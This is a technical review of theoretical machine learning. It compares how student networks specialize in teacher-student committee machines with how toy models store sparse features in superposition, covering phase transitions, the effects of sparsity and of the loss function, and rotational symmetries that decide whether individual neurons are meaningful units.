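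A student with m neurons learns the teacher's strongest units, m of them up to logarithmic factors, and the contribution of the rest remains as error. In one simulation by Ren and colleagues, the teacher had 1,024 units, and the output weight of the p-th unit was proportional to p^(−0.8). A student that learned exactly the strongest 100 would miss only about 3.5% of the variance. When features are this unequal, a network with a tenth as many neurons as features can use each neuron for a single feature and still perform well.

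It is an open question how an erf student should approximate a teacher whose neurons have unequal output weights. Copying a neuron with a larger output weight recovers more of the teacher's nonlinear part, so a student with fewer neurons than its teacher would probably do best to copy the neurons with the largest output weights and use one neuron for a weighted average of the others. Şimşek and colleagues do not test this.

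Learning the strongest features does not by itself produce monosemantic neurons. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes quadratic networks in which the teacher's output weights fall off as a power of their rank. A narrow student again recovers the strongest directions in order, and the lowest error a student with n neurons can reach is the error left after fitting the teacher's top n units exactly. But a quadratic student's output depends only on the combined matrix of its weights, so mixing the neurons' weight vectors by a rotation leaves the output unchanged. Ben Arous and colleagues therefore measure whether the neurons together span a teacher direction, rather than whether any one neuron matches it. Such a student can reach the lowest possible error even if every neuron responds to several of the features it has learned.

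## Change driven by data and change driven by sparsity

Elhage and colleagues show that their toy model, a narrow network, starts to store features in superposition once the features are sparse enough. They call this a phase change, which is also how physicists describe specialization. But the two changes seem to have different causes. A committee machine specializes when it has enough training examples, while the toy model trains on an unlimited supply of inputs and changes when the features become sparser.

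### Ignored, dedicated or shared

Elhage and colleagues distinguish three outcomes for a feature. The network can ignore it, give it its own dimension, or store it in superposition. To map these outcomes, they trained networks with two features and one hidden dimension. The first feature had an importance of 1, and the importance of the second ranged from 0.1 to 10. The probability that a feature is active ranged from 1 to 0.01. When the features were dense, the network kept the more important one. When they were sparse enough, it stored both, with weights of opposite sign.

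A short calculation, which is not from their paper, shows why. Suppose that both features have an importance of 1 and take values spread uniformly between 0 and 1 when active. With weights of 1 and −1 and no offsets, the network outputs ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exact. If both are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3. Both features are active with probability p², which makes the expected loss

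p²/3

The network could instead keep one feature and always guess the mean, p/2, for the other. The loss is then the variance of the missing feature:

p/3 − p²/4

Sharing has a lower loss than dropping a feature when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. At p = 0.01, its loss is about a hundredth of the loss from dropping a feature. If the second feature has an importance I below 1, the threshold falls to 4I/(2 + 5I), which is 0.44 for I = 0.5 and 0.16 for I = 0.1. Above the threshold, ignoring the second feature gives the lower loss.

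These thresholds apply only to an untuned pair, with weights of exactly 1 and −1 and no offsets. Without the ReLU, a pair with weights of ±1/√2 and offsets of p/2 would have the same loss as dropping one feature, if the features are equally important. Adding the ReLU raises any negative output to zero, which is closer to the true value. A tuned pair therefore has a lower loss than dropping one feature at every p below 1, so 4/7 is not a true phase boundary. A boundary remains when the features differ in importance, because dropping the less important one is still best if both are dense enough.

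Elhage and colleagues confirmed that the change is abrupt in a simplified version of the model with a few fixed weight configurations. The losses of two configurations cross, and the best weights jump from one to the other. Elhage and colleagues found a similar jump when five features, each active on 5% of inputs, were represented in two dimensions. The best arrangement was a regular pentagon, which stretched gradually as they made one feature rarer. When that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement became two opposed pairs, without the rare feature. Gradient descent often got stuck in the worse arrangement, as it can in committee machines with S-shaped units.

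This jump differs from specialization because, in the storage model, sparsity changes which weights are best, even with unlimited data. In a committee machine as wide as its teacher, more data make up for the rarity of the best weights but do not change which weights are best.

### A gradual change in a similar model

The change need not be abrupt in every model of superposition. Scherlis and colleagues measure how much of a dimension a feature has to itself, which they call its capacity:

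C_i = |W_i|⁴ / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

A feature with its own dimension has a capacity of 1, and each feature in an opposed pair has a capacity of ½. In their network of quadratic neurons, the best capacities depend on the features' importance and on κ, the average fourth power of a feature with variance one.

In an example with six features and three neurons, where five of the features have an importance of 1, sparsity makes the change in the sixth feature's capacity gradual. If κ is 9, as for Gaussian values that are nonzero on a third of inputs, their formulas give the sixth feature no capacity up to an importance of 0.36. Its capacity then rises steadily and reaches 1 at an importance of 1.82. For dense Gaussian inputs, κ is 3 and both limits move to an importance of 1, so the feature goes from ignored to fully represented in one jump.

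### Why overlaps are not enough for sparse features

Adding sparsity to the theory of specialization is difficult because it describes the hidden weights entirely by their overlaps. This description relies on Gaussian inputs, as *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (2026) points out, so the overlaps are not enough when the inputs are sparse.

A unit with weights (1, 0) and a unit with weights (0.71, 0.71) receive sums with the same distribution on standard Gaussian inputs, because both weight vectors have length one. If each input is instead active with probability 0.01, and uniform between 0 and 1 when active, the two sums still have the same variance, but their distributions differ. The first sum is nonzero on 1% of inputs and can reach 1, while the second is nonzero on 2% and almost never exceeds 0.71. With an offset of −0.71, the first unit fires on 0.29% of inputs and the second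 on 0.005%.

The same problem affects the error, which depends on the average product of two units' activations. Compare two pairs of ReLU units, both with an overlap of zero:

| Weights of the two units | Average product, Gaussian inputs | Average product, sparse inputs |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.159 | 0.000025 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 0.159 | 0.00166 |

On the sparse inputs, the average product is 66 times larger for the units that mix features. Overlaps between these units and the individual features would show the mixing, but not how much harm the mixing does, which depends on how often the features are active together.

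The Gaussian theory can also fail partway through training. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained networks to distinguish signals that varied slowly from one input to the next from signals that varied quickly. For a network with eight hidden neurons and 400 non-Gaussian inputs, a theory based on equivalent Gaussian inputs predicted the test error well at first. It failed once some neurons concentrated their weights on a small group of neighboring inputs, because the weighted sums of their inputs were no longer Gaussian.

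Sparse inputs do not necessarily cause this concentration. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, trained soft committee machines with ten S-shaped units on a similar task and varied the excess kurtosis of the inputs (κ − 3). The units' weights concentrated on neighboring inputs when it was −0.93, where the values had thin tails, but spread out in waves when it was 3.28. Sparse features also have positive excess kurtosis, so a theory that predicts narrow weights only because the inputs are sparse would be wrong for this task. The result doesn't transfer directly to superposition, since neighboring inputs were correlated and a unit whose weights cover a small patch of inputs does not necessarily respond to one feature.

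### A different set of order parameters

Physicists can still describe some sparse models with a few numbers. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, studied a version of the storage model with a very large number of equally common and equally important features. Its encoding and decoding weights can differ. They found that three numbers determine its loss at a given sparsity:

- the strength a with which each feature reaches its own output;
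- the offset b;
- the typical size σ of the interference from other features.

In one trained network with 512 features and p = 4.5%, a was 1.29 and b was −0.18, and both varied by only about 0.01 between features. The interference is a sum of many small contributions, so it becomes nearly Gaussian in large networks. The feature's own signal does not become Gaussian, and the calculation treats the feature being on and being off as separate cases.

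Sparse features therefore do not rule out statistical physics methods. But these order parameters measure how well the network recovers its features, whereas the overlaps in a committee machine show which student unit matches which teacher unit.

### Small datasets and stored examples

Holding sparsity fixed and limiting the data gives a more direct comparison with specialization. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) did this in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, using 10,000 features, each active with probability 0.001. They scaled every input to length one and mostly used networks with two hidden dimensions.

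With few examples, the feature directions looked disordered, but the hidden vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network had memorized the examples instead of learning the features. With many examples, it stored five features in a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. In between, neither arrangement was regular, and the error on new inputs rose before it fell, a pattern called double descent.

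When a committee machine has too little data, its units instead all learn the teacher's average. Storing examples is more like the memorization solution of Barbier and colleagues, where the units take on distinct roles without matching the teacher's features.

Adam Jermyn replicated the experiment and found the same three regimes, but at different dataset sizes. The features appeared at about 20,000 examples, compared with 5,000 in the original, and neither he nor the original authors could explain the difference. He then varied the sparsity and found that networks began to store features once each feature had appeared in the data about ten times. The required number of examples is therefore roughly

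10/p

Changing the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, did not move this point. With more hidden dimensions, the pattern was less clear.

This threshold differs from the one for specialization, which is a number of examples per weight. At p = 0.001, a feature appears ten times in about 10,000 examples, but at p = 0.01 it takes only about 1,000, even though the network has the same number of weights. Every example in a committee machine with dense inputs carries information about every teacher unit, whereas a sparse example carries information about only the few features active in it.

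Too little training can have a similar effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained storage models with 20 hidden dimensions. After 1,500 training steps, some networks with enough dimensions for every feature seemed to use superposition when the features were very sparse. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension and the loss was close to zero, because the rare features had needed longer to learn. When there were more features than dimensions, networks with more features per dimension began to share dimensions at lower sparsity.

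Sparsity thus has two opposite effects. It reduces the error caused by features sharing a dimension, but the network also needs more examples or more training to learn each feature. If an experiment varies only sparsity, researchers can mistake one effect for the other.

### More data can mean more sharing

The storage model also has a data-driven transition much like specialization. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied six features in two dimensions, with exactly one feature active in each example. They worked out which weights are most probable given the training data. For P examples, the most probable arrangement is roughly the one that minimizes

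P·L + λ ln P

where L is the arrangement's average loss and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures how precisely the weights must be set. A smaller λ means that the arrangement occupies a larger volume of weight space.

| Arrangement | Loss L | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, one feature left out | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Hexagon, all six features stored | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

The pentagon leaves two weights and an offset for the sixth feature almost free to vary. The hexagon fixes all three, and each fixed parameter adds ½ to λ. With little data, the pentagon is more probable because its larger volume outweighs its higher loss. As the amount of data grows, the difference in loss matters more, and the hexagon becomes more probable. The theory predicted this change at about 600 examples, and Chen and colleagues saw it between 600 and 700 when they sampled weights from the posterior.

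The same trade-off between error and entropy delays specialization. The hexagon always has lower loss than the pentagon, but it becomes the more probable arrangement only when there is enough data. In this respect, specialization is more like the step from pentagon to hexagon than the onset of superposition in the phase diagram of Elhage and colleagues.

However, more data has opposite effects on mixing in the two models. In a committee machine, more data leads each student unit to match one teacher unit. In the storage model, it leads the network to fit a sixth feature into the same two dimensions, which increases interference between neighboring directions. If real networks behave like the storage model, more training data might produce more superposition.

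Ordinary training need not follow these steps. Chen and colleagues started gradient descent near a square and saw long plateaus at several of the predicted arrangements. They saw a square turn into a pentagon, but never a pentagon into a hexagon. They propose that every change during training has a counterpart in the distribution of probable weights, but not the other way around.

### How width limits the number of stored features

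Large storage models have another transition, which depends on width. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained networks with different numbers of hidden dimensions, m, on 10,000 equally important features. When an average of 50 features were active at once, narrow networks stored some features and dropped the rest, even though all the features were statistically identical. The fraction stored rose continuously with m until it reached one.

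The explanation compares the costs of storing a feature and dropping it. The cost of dropping a feature does not depend on the width. The cost of storing it comes from interference, which grows with the average number of active features E and shrinks as the network gets wider. For sparse features, the two are comparable when m is around

E ln(n/E)

where n is the total number of features. With E = 50 and n = 10,000, this is about 265, up to a constant factor. If some features are more common than others, the network stores the common ones first and needs a greater width to store them all.

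On both sides of this transition, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, so the transition is not the onset of superposition. Guo and colleagues show why with the same opposed pair as in the two-feature calculation. For independent features with small p, adding one more feature to a full network removes a loss proportional to p and adds one proportional only to p². A network with too few dimensions for such features therefore always does better with some superposition.

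The result also seems to limit the theory of Cowsik and colleagues, which assumes that a large network treats all features alike. They found that smaller networks treated features unequally at low p and narrow width, and attributed this to the networks' small size. Guo and colleagues found that the inequality persists with 10,000 features, so some of the inequality Cowsik and colleagues saw may have been a sign of dropped features.

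*Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) used the storage model, with features of unequal importance, to study narrow students. Below a critical width, the students' loss could not fall below a certain floor, regardless of initialization. The paper's formula for this floor had a correlation of 0.93 with the measured values but an average error of 94%, so it predicts how the floor varies better than its actual value.

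*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies the simpler problem of whether a network can tell which features are present from a set of stored directions. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and its output must be positive exactly when the feature is present. The paper proves that, with suitable directions for n features in m dimensions, the network almost always succeeds on random combinations of up to about m/log n active features. It can guarantee success on every combination only for far fewer active features, around √m when the directions are as evenly spread as possible. Ignoring constant factors, a network with 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features could handle about 109 random features at once, but only about 32 in the worst case.

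The limit for random combinations depends on m and n in almost the same way as the critical width of Guo and colleagues, so storing every feature becomes worthwhile at close to the width at which the network can still tell the features apart. Neither theory covers learning from a limited dataset, so neither predicts how many examples a network needs to find these directions.

### What changes at each transition

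| Model | What varies | What changes | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU committee machine (Afanah and Rosenow) | Examples per weight | How closely each student unit matches one teacher unit | Continuous |
| erf committee machine with three or more units (Biehl and colleagues) | Examples per weight | The same | Abrupt |
| Two features in one dimension (Elhage and colleagues) | Sparsity and importance | Which features the network stores, and whether they share | Abrupt |
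| Quadratic neurons, sparse features (Scherlis and colleagues) | Importance | Each feature's share of a dimension | Continuous |
| Six features in two dimensions (Chen and colleagues) | Number of examples | Number of stored features | Abrupt |
| Many equal features (Guo and colleagues) | Width | Fraction of features stored | Continuous |

Both kinds of model have abrupt and continuous transitions, and which type occurs depends on details such as the activation function and the input distribution. The type of transition is therefore poor evidence that two changes have the same cause. It is more informative to compare what stops being interchangeable in each model. In a committee machine, the student units are interchangeable until each matches a particular teacher unit. In the networks of Guo and colleagues, the features are interchangeable, but a narrow network stores only some of them, and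 a wider network treats them all alike again.

The storage model's transitions also do not determine which neuron represents which feature, because rotating its linear hidden layer does not change the loss. A committee machine specializes by matching individual units to features, but the storage model can go through every transition in the table without this matching.

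## Computing more functions than there are neurons

A model that has a ReLU on every hidden neuron, and is trained on a task that needs those ReLUs, is closer to a narrow committee machine than the storage model is. Elhage and colleagues built such a model in 2022, and researchers have since trained a simpler version, in which 50 ReLU neurons must compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. In teacher-student terms, the teacher has 100 units, each with its own input and output, and the student has 50. These experiments combine a shortage of neurons with sparse features, but the outcome also depends on the loss function.

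### Absolute values from 40 neurons

Elhage and colleagues first added a ReLU to each hidden neuron of the storage model, which was enough to align features with neurons. With ten features of unequal importance and five neurons, every neuron was monosemantic when each feature was active on at least about half of the inputs. When features were active on at most 4% of inputs, each used a pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. But copying an input does not require a ReLU, and the trained networks bypassed it where possible, for example by raising the offsets until the neurons behaved linearly.

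They therefore changed the task to computing absolute values, with separate weights for the two layers:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Each feature now lies between −1 and 1 when active, and output i should equal |x_i|. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), two neurons can compute the absolute value of one feature exactly. With three features and six neurons, training produced this solution.

In the main experiment, a network with 100 features and 40 neurons was trained on squared error weighted by importance. Each feature was 20% less important than the one before. Forty neurons can compute the outputs for 20 features exactly, and the top 20 carry about 99% of the total importance. The network therefore had little to gain from the other 80, but sparsity still changed what the neurons did.

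| Probability p that a feature is active | Neurons after training |
|---|---|
| 1 and 0.3 | All monosemantic |
| 0.1 | A few are slightly polysemantic |
| 0.03 | A few are highly polysemantic and represent less important features |
| 0.01 and 0.003 | More are polysemantic, and they mix more features |
| 0.001 | All highly polysemantic |

At intermediate sparsity, the same layer contained both polysemantic neurons and monosemantic ones, which were mostly for the important features. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate such a neuron most strongly would think it was monosemantic.

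Elhage and colleagues also explained how some of the shared neurons work. In a simplified example, a neuron reads 2x₁ − ½x₂ and feeds outputs 1 and 2 with weights ½ and 2. If x₂ is active and negative, output 2 receives the correct value |x₂|, but output 1 wrongly receives a quarter of it. If x₁ is active and positive, output 1 is correct, but output 2 receives 4x₁, a much larger error. A second neuron then inhibits output 2 so strongly that its sum becomes negative, and the mechanism relies on the output ReLU to set this sum to zero. Shi and colleagues caution that this analysis establishes the mechanism only in the network that Elhage and colleagues inspected, and that the solutions of such small models depend on the architecture and the loss.

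### The model that seemed to compute 100 functions

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) tested a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms on a small network with known contents. The network had 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1 when active, and 50 ReLU neurons. A fixed random matrix turned the inputs into 1,000 numbers. The neurons took these numbers as input and added their results to them, so a skip connection carried the input around the neurons. The transposed matrix then converted the total back into 100 outputs. Output i had to equal x_i + ReLU(x_i), so the neurons only had to supply the ReLU.

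A simple solution dedicates one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignores the other 50 functions. The trained network had a lower squared error than this monosemantic baseline, and each of its neurons contributed to several functions. Braun and colleagues suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, but they could not settle whether it did, so they called it "compressed computation" instead.

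No general limit prevents 50 neurons from computing 100 functions of sparse inputs. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of logical functions, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n functions. Ignoring constant factors, the limit for 50 neurons is more than 600 functions. The paper also constructs networks that come close to this limit.

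But Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different source for the network's advantage. The 100 random directions in the 1,000-number space are not exactly perpendicular, so the skip connection leaks about 3% of each input, with a random sign, into every other output. The neurons can lower the error by correcting these leaks. The network is equivalent to one without a skip connection that learns the labels

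y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M mixes the inputs. Nobody had intended this second term.

Bhagat and colleagues then varied M directly. With M set to zero, the trained network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. Ignoring a feature adds an average of 1/6 to the loss whenever that feature is active, so ignoring half of the features gives a baseline loss of 1/12, or 0.0833, per feature. The network's advantage over the baseline grew with the size of the random entries in M, up to a standard deviation of about 0.03. When a network trained with mixing was trained further on clean labels, its loss went straight back to the baseline, so the mixing had done more than help it find a good solution. The neurons' read and write directions also lay mostly among the 50 strongest directions of M.

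Networks trained on clean labels did beat 0.0833 when features were active on more than about 20% of inputs, but not by sharing neurons. They still computed about half of the functions with one neuron each. For the rest, they used the other neurons' activity to add a roughly constant amount to the output, which compensated for the architecture's lack of offsets. A hand-built network of this kind did as well or better.

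### A code of five to seven neurons per feature

Heimersheim, an author of both papers, returned to the problem in July 2026. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the skip connection and kept the 100 inputs and 50 neurons, with each feature active 2% of the time. The network trained on squared error again computed only half of the functions. They then trained it on the average fourth power of the error, which penalizes a few large errors much more than many small ones, and its computation was spread almost evenly over all 100 features.

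The unevenness of the errors across features is measured by their standard deviation divided by their mean. A network that computes half of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest scores 1, and the networks trained on squared error scored 0.999. With exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 instead of 2, the scores were between 0.028 and 0.046, so 4 is not a special exponent.

In the fourth-power network, each feature has large positive weights, about 0.34 on average, to a set of five to seven neurons, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call its codeword. Its weights to the other neurons are slightly negative, about −0.02, which keeps those neurons off when the feature is positive. Every neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. Two random codewords of this length share only 0.6 neurons on average, so the combination of active neurons still identifies the feature. When Ferreira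 da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto another feature's codeword of the same length, the second feature always had the largest output.

A neuron in this code has an overlap of only about 0.3 with each of its 11 features, far from the one-to-one match of a specialized student unit. However, each neuron can have a different set of features, unlike the units on the plateau before specialization.

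The output weights are almost exactly proportional to the pseudoinverse of the input weights (cosine similarity 0.996), which is the best linear way to undo them. Replacing the output weights with a scaled pseudoinverse raises the fourth-power loss by 15%. The half-and-half solution has about 28 times the trained network's loss, or about 26 times with a constant added to the ignored outputs.

It hardly matters which neurons belong to which feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the learned codewords with artificial ones and described all the weights with three numbers: the weight within a codeword, the weight outside it, and the scale of the decoder. The best of these networks had five-neuron codewords with as little overlap as possible, and its loss was 1.12 times that of the trained network. Random codewords whose overlap had not been minimized gave 1.9 times the loss.

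The network resembles a construction in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, a 2024 paper that proposed random sparse codes of this kind before anyone had seen training produce them. The match is loose because the construction computes logical functions of features that are either on or off. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* reports similar codes in a small ReLU network with a different task, which is to output which inputs are active but not how strongly. A Bloom filter stores a set compactly by marking several positions in a shared list for each item. Codes that share neurons are therefore not specific to one task.

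### Why the exponent decides

A calculation with two features and one ReLU neuron, which is not in either paper, shows why a higher exponent favors sharing. Suppose that one feature is active with a positive value v, and that it is equally likely to be either of the two. If the neuron is dedicated to one feature, the error is zero half of the time and v the other half. With exponent q, the average loss is

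½ v^q

If the neuron instead adds up both features and sends half of its activation to each output, the active feature's output is v/2 too low and the other output is v/2 too high. The loss is

2 (v/2)^q

Sharing and dedication both give a loss of v²/2 under squared error. Under fourth-power error, sharing gives v⁴/8, a quarter of the v⁴/2 that dedication gives. The average loss over the values a feature can take, ignoring inputs where both features are active, is p/6 for both options under squared error. Under fourth-power error, it is p/40 for sharing and p/10 for dedication. Sharing gives a lower loss for every exponent above 2, which agrees with the experiments.

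Dedicated and shared neurons tie under squared error, so the error doesn't explain why those networks ended up with dedicated neurons. Inputs where both features are active break the tie, but they slightly favor sharing, which has about 0.25% lower error at p = 0.02. Something else, perhaps the course of training, must have led to the half-and-half solution.

The same tie occurs with 100 features and 50 neurons. When a single feature is active and positive, the outputs are proportional to its value, and a 100-by-100 table shows how strongly each feature reaches each output. Ideally, the table would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. But the signals pass through only 50 neurons, so the table has a rank of at most 50. By a standard theorem in linear algebra, its squared errors must add up to at least 50. Ignoring half of the features gives exactly 50, and so does an invertible sharing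 code with a pseudoinverse decoder, provided that none of its input weights is negative. No network of this form can therefore beat 0.0833 when features occur one at a time. This limit does not apply to the model of Elhage and colleagues because it has offsets and output ReLUs, which can remove errors after the signals leave the neurons. That may be why it used superposition even under squared error.

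Changing the exponent makes a much larger difference here than in the example with two features. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, use a known bound on how much F features must leak into one another's outputs when d neurons carry them and a linear decoder returns each one at full strength. The mean squared leak is at least

(F − d) / (d(F − 1))

For 100 features and 50 neurons this is 1/99, so an active feature shifts each of the other 99 outputs by about 10% of the feature's value. The squares of these 99 errors add up to as much as the squared error from ignoring the feature, but their fourth powers add up to only about 1% of the fourth power of that error.

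A network can also reduce its leaks by weakening its outputs. If the leaks are all the same size and only one feature is active, the fourth-power loss is lowest when each output has 82% of its correct strength. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured 81%. The close agreement may be partly luck, since at p = 0.02 an active feature is accompanied by at least one other 86% of the time. By the same estimate, the loss should be 89 times lower than with the half-and-half solution, but the trained network's loss was only 28 times lower.

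In one of the paper's comparisons, the fourth-power network has a far lower squared error than the half-and-half solution, but each feature's error is measured only on inputs where that feature is positive. This leaves out the errors at outputs that should be zero, where most of the leaks end up, so the comparison does not show that the fourth-power network has a lower total squared error. For a single active feature, the rank limit implies that a network with outputs at 81% strength has a total squared error at least 38% higher than the half-and-half solution. Which network is better therefore depends on whether many small false signals matter more than a few missing features.

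Borobia and colleagues repeated the comparison of the two losses in larger networks, with 50 to 400 neurons and two or four times as many features. Squared error always left some features with very weak input weights. They also calculated how many features can be active at once before no linear rule can always detect whether the hardest feature to read is active. With 100 neurons and 200 features, this limit averaged 6.0 for the fourth-power networks, 4.4 for untrained random codes and 1.0 for the squared-error networks. Spreading features over the neurons in almost any way thus gives much of the benefit of sharing. Training with the fourth-power loss improved on a random code at every width, but its relative advantage fell from 42% with 50 neurons to 18% with 400.

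### Cross-entropy and neurons that fire one at a time

Language models usually train on cross-entropy rather than either of these losses. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) argue that this loss can favor polysemantic neurons even when superposition is impossible.

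Their example has four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and exactly one is present at a time. Each has a different correct next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off.

- If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty. Otherwise it has to guess among three tokens, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron fires for A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

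The polysemantic neuron performs better, even though the layer has no overlapping directions and nothing downstream can distinguish A from B. It merges its features, like the averaging neuron in a narrow committee machine.

This preference grows stronger as features get rarer. In this kind of model, the neuron lowers the loss by exactly the entropy of its own on-off state, which is highest when it fires on half of the inputs. With 100 equally common features, a neuron dedicated to one of them lowers the loss by 0.056, while a neuron that fires for any of 50 lowers it by 0.69. A dedicated neuron would be best only for a feature that is present about half of the time.

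Under squared error, the preference disappears. In the example with four features, the loss is ½ whether the neuron fires for one feature or two. With 100 equally common features, it is 0.98 however the neuron divides them. Bricken and colleagues also note that squared error can be equal for monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, and that it can be lower for monosemantic ones when features differ in importance.

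The argument came out of failed attempts to build monosemantic language models. Jermyn and colleagues had made toy models more monosemantic without raising their loss, which gave some reason to expect that larger models would only need the right training. Bricken and colleagues tried to make activations sparse during training, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons could still be polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture cannot make a language model fully monosemantic. The one-neuron example supports this conclusion only for models with too few neurons to represent every feature separately, because a model with enough neurons would not have to merge any features.

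### The loss in committee-machine theory

In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's main comparison, every network had the same width ratio and sparsity, and only the exponent in the loss determined whether each neuron served one feature or eleven. So a shortage of neurons and sparse features are not enough to predict polysemantic neurons. The theory of committee machines almost always assumes squared error, under which dedicated and shared neurons can achieve the same loss, and training may then settle on copies. A result that derives one-to-one matching from squared error could fail for a network trained on cross-entropy, even if the rest of the theory applied.

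The tie also requires a separate output for each feature, which a standard committee machine does not have. Suppose that two teacher units each depend on one sparse feature and the student has a single ReLU neuron, but the network only has to output the sum ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is exact when only one feature is active, whatever the exponent, and makes errors only when both are active with opposite signs. Its average squared error is p²/12, compared with p/6 for a neuron that copies one teacher unit, so at p = 0.02 the shared neuron's error is 100 times smaller. Sparse inputs should therefore push a narrow ReLU committee machine toward shared neurons even under squared error.

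## When individual neurons are the right units to look at

The number of features a neuron responds to matters only if the neuron is a meaningful unit. In some layers it isn't, because we can replace every neuron with a mixture of several neurons without changing the network's outputs. A neuron that responded to one feature then responds to many. The layer's symmetries determine whether such a replacement exists.

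### Swapping units and rotating them

Swapping two hidden units of a committee machine never changes its output, but rotating them usually does. For two units with weight vectors J₁ and J₂, a rotation by 45 degrees gives the new vectors

(J₁ + J₂)/√2 and (J₂ − J₁)/√2

If each original unit receives a sum of 1 on some input, the rotated units receive 1.41 and 0. With ReLU units, the output therefore falls from 2 to 1.41. If J₁ and J₂ are perpendicular and have length one, the average squared difference between the two outputs on Gaussian inputs is 0.32, about a quarter of the average squared output.

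Units that square their input are an exception. On the same input, their output is 1² + 1² = 2 before the rotation and 1.41² + 0² = 2 after it. The same is true for every input and any number of units. If W is the matrix whose rows are the weight vectors, the output is

(J₁·x)² + … + (J_K·x)² = xᵀWᵀWx

A rotation replaces W with OW, where OᵀO is the identity matrix, and

(OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW

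The output depends on the weights only through WᵀW. A student that has learned this matrix perfectly may have the teacher's weight vectors or any rotation of them, so more data cannot match its individual units to the teacher's. Units that cube their input do not have this symmetry. On the input above, rotating the weight vectors would raise their output from 2 to 2.83.

Rotations also leave far more freedom than swaps. There are 100! ways to order 100 units, a number whose natural logarithm is 364. A rotation of 100 units has 4,950 adjustable angles. In a network with 200 inputs, and therefore 20,000 weights, the output leaves about a quarter of the weights' freedom undetermined. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* that this freedom is too large for a small hint about the teacher's weights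 to remove. Output weights with different signs don't remove it either, because if half of them are 1 and half are −1, the units within each half can still rotate among themselves.

Prior information about the teacher's weights can break the rotational symmetry. Suppose every teacher weight is 1 or −1, and the student's weights are restricted to the same values. Rotating the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) by 45 degrees produces entries of √2 and 0, which the restriction rules out. Only swaps and changes of sign remain, and neither mixes units. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* predicts that quadratic students specialize only if the weights are discrete. With Gaussian weights and no noise in the labels, a quadratic student can predict perfectly without recovering any teacher unit.

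Even when a function has special directions, the units that compute it may not align with them. The function 4x₁² + x₂² weights x₁² and x₂² differently, so x₁ and x₂ are special directions. But the function is also exactly the sum of two squaring units with inputs √2·x₁ + x₂/√2 and √2·x₁ − x₂/√2, and each unit responds to both x₁ and x₂.

### A layer without neurons

The output of the basic storage model, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), also depends on W only through WᵀW, so rotating its hidden layer doesn't change the output. For example, with two features, two hidden dimensions and W equal to the identity matrix, the first hidden coordinate responds only to the first feature. After a 45-degree rotation, both coordinates respond to both features, but every output is the same. Whether the first coordinate is monosemantic therefore depends on a rotation that has no effect on what the model computes. Superposition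 doesn't depend on the rotation, because it concerns the number of stored features and the angles between their directions, which stay the same.

A layer may have even more freedom when its input and output weights can differ. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the vectors with which a language model represents words. Multiplying every vector by an invertible matrix and the following weights by its inverse changes what the coordinates mean but not how the model behaves. Elhage and colleagues also list the residual stream, the running total that the layers of a transformer language model read and add to, as having no privileged basis. The neurons between a transformer's attention layers do have one, because each applies its own activation function.

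Adding a ReLU to each hidden coordinate of the storage model gives it a privileged basis too, so the entries of W show directly which neuron responds to which feature. In their experiment with ten features and five neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each sparsity and examined the best one. As features became rarer, dedicated neurons disappeared a few at a time:

| Probability that a feature is active | Dedicated neurons | Shared neurons |
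|---|---|---|
| At least about 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| About 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2, for three features |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3, for five features |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4, for six features |
| 0.08 or less | 0 | 5 |

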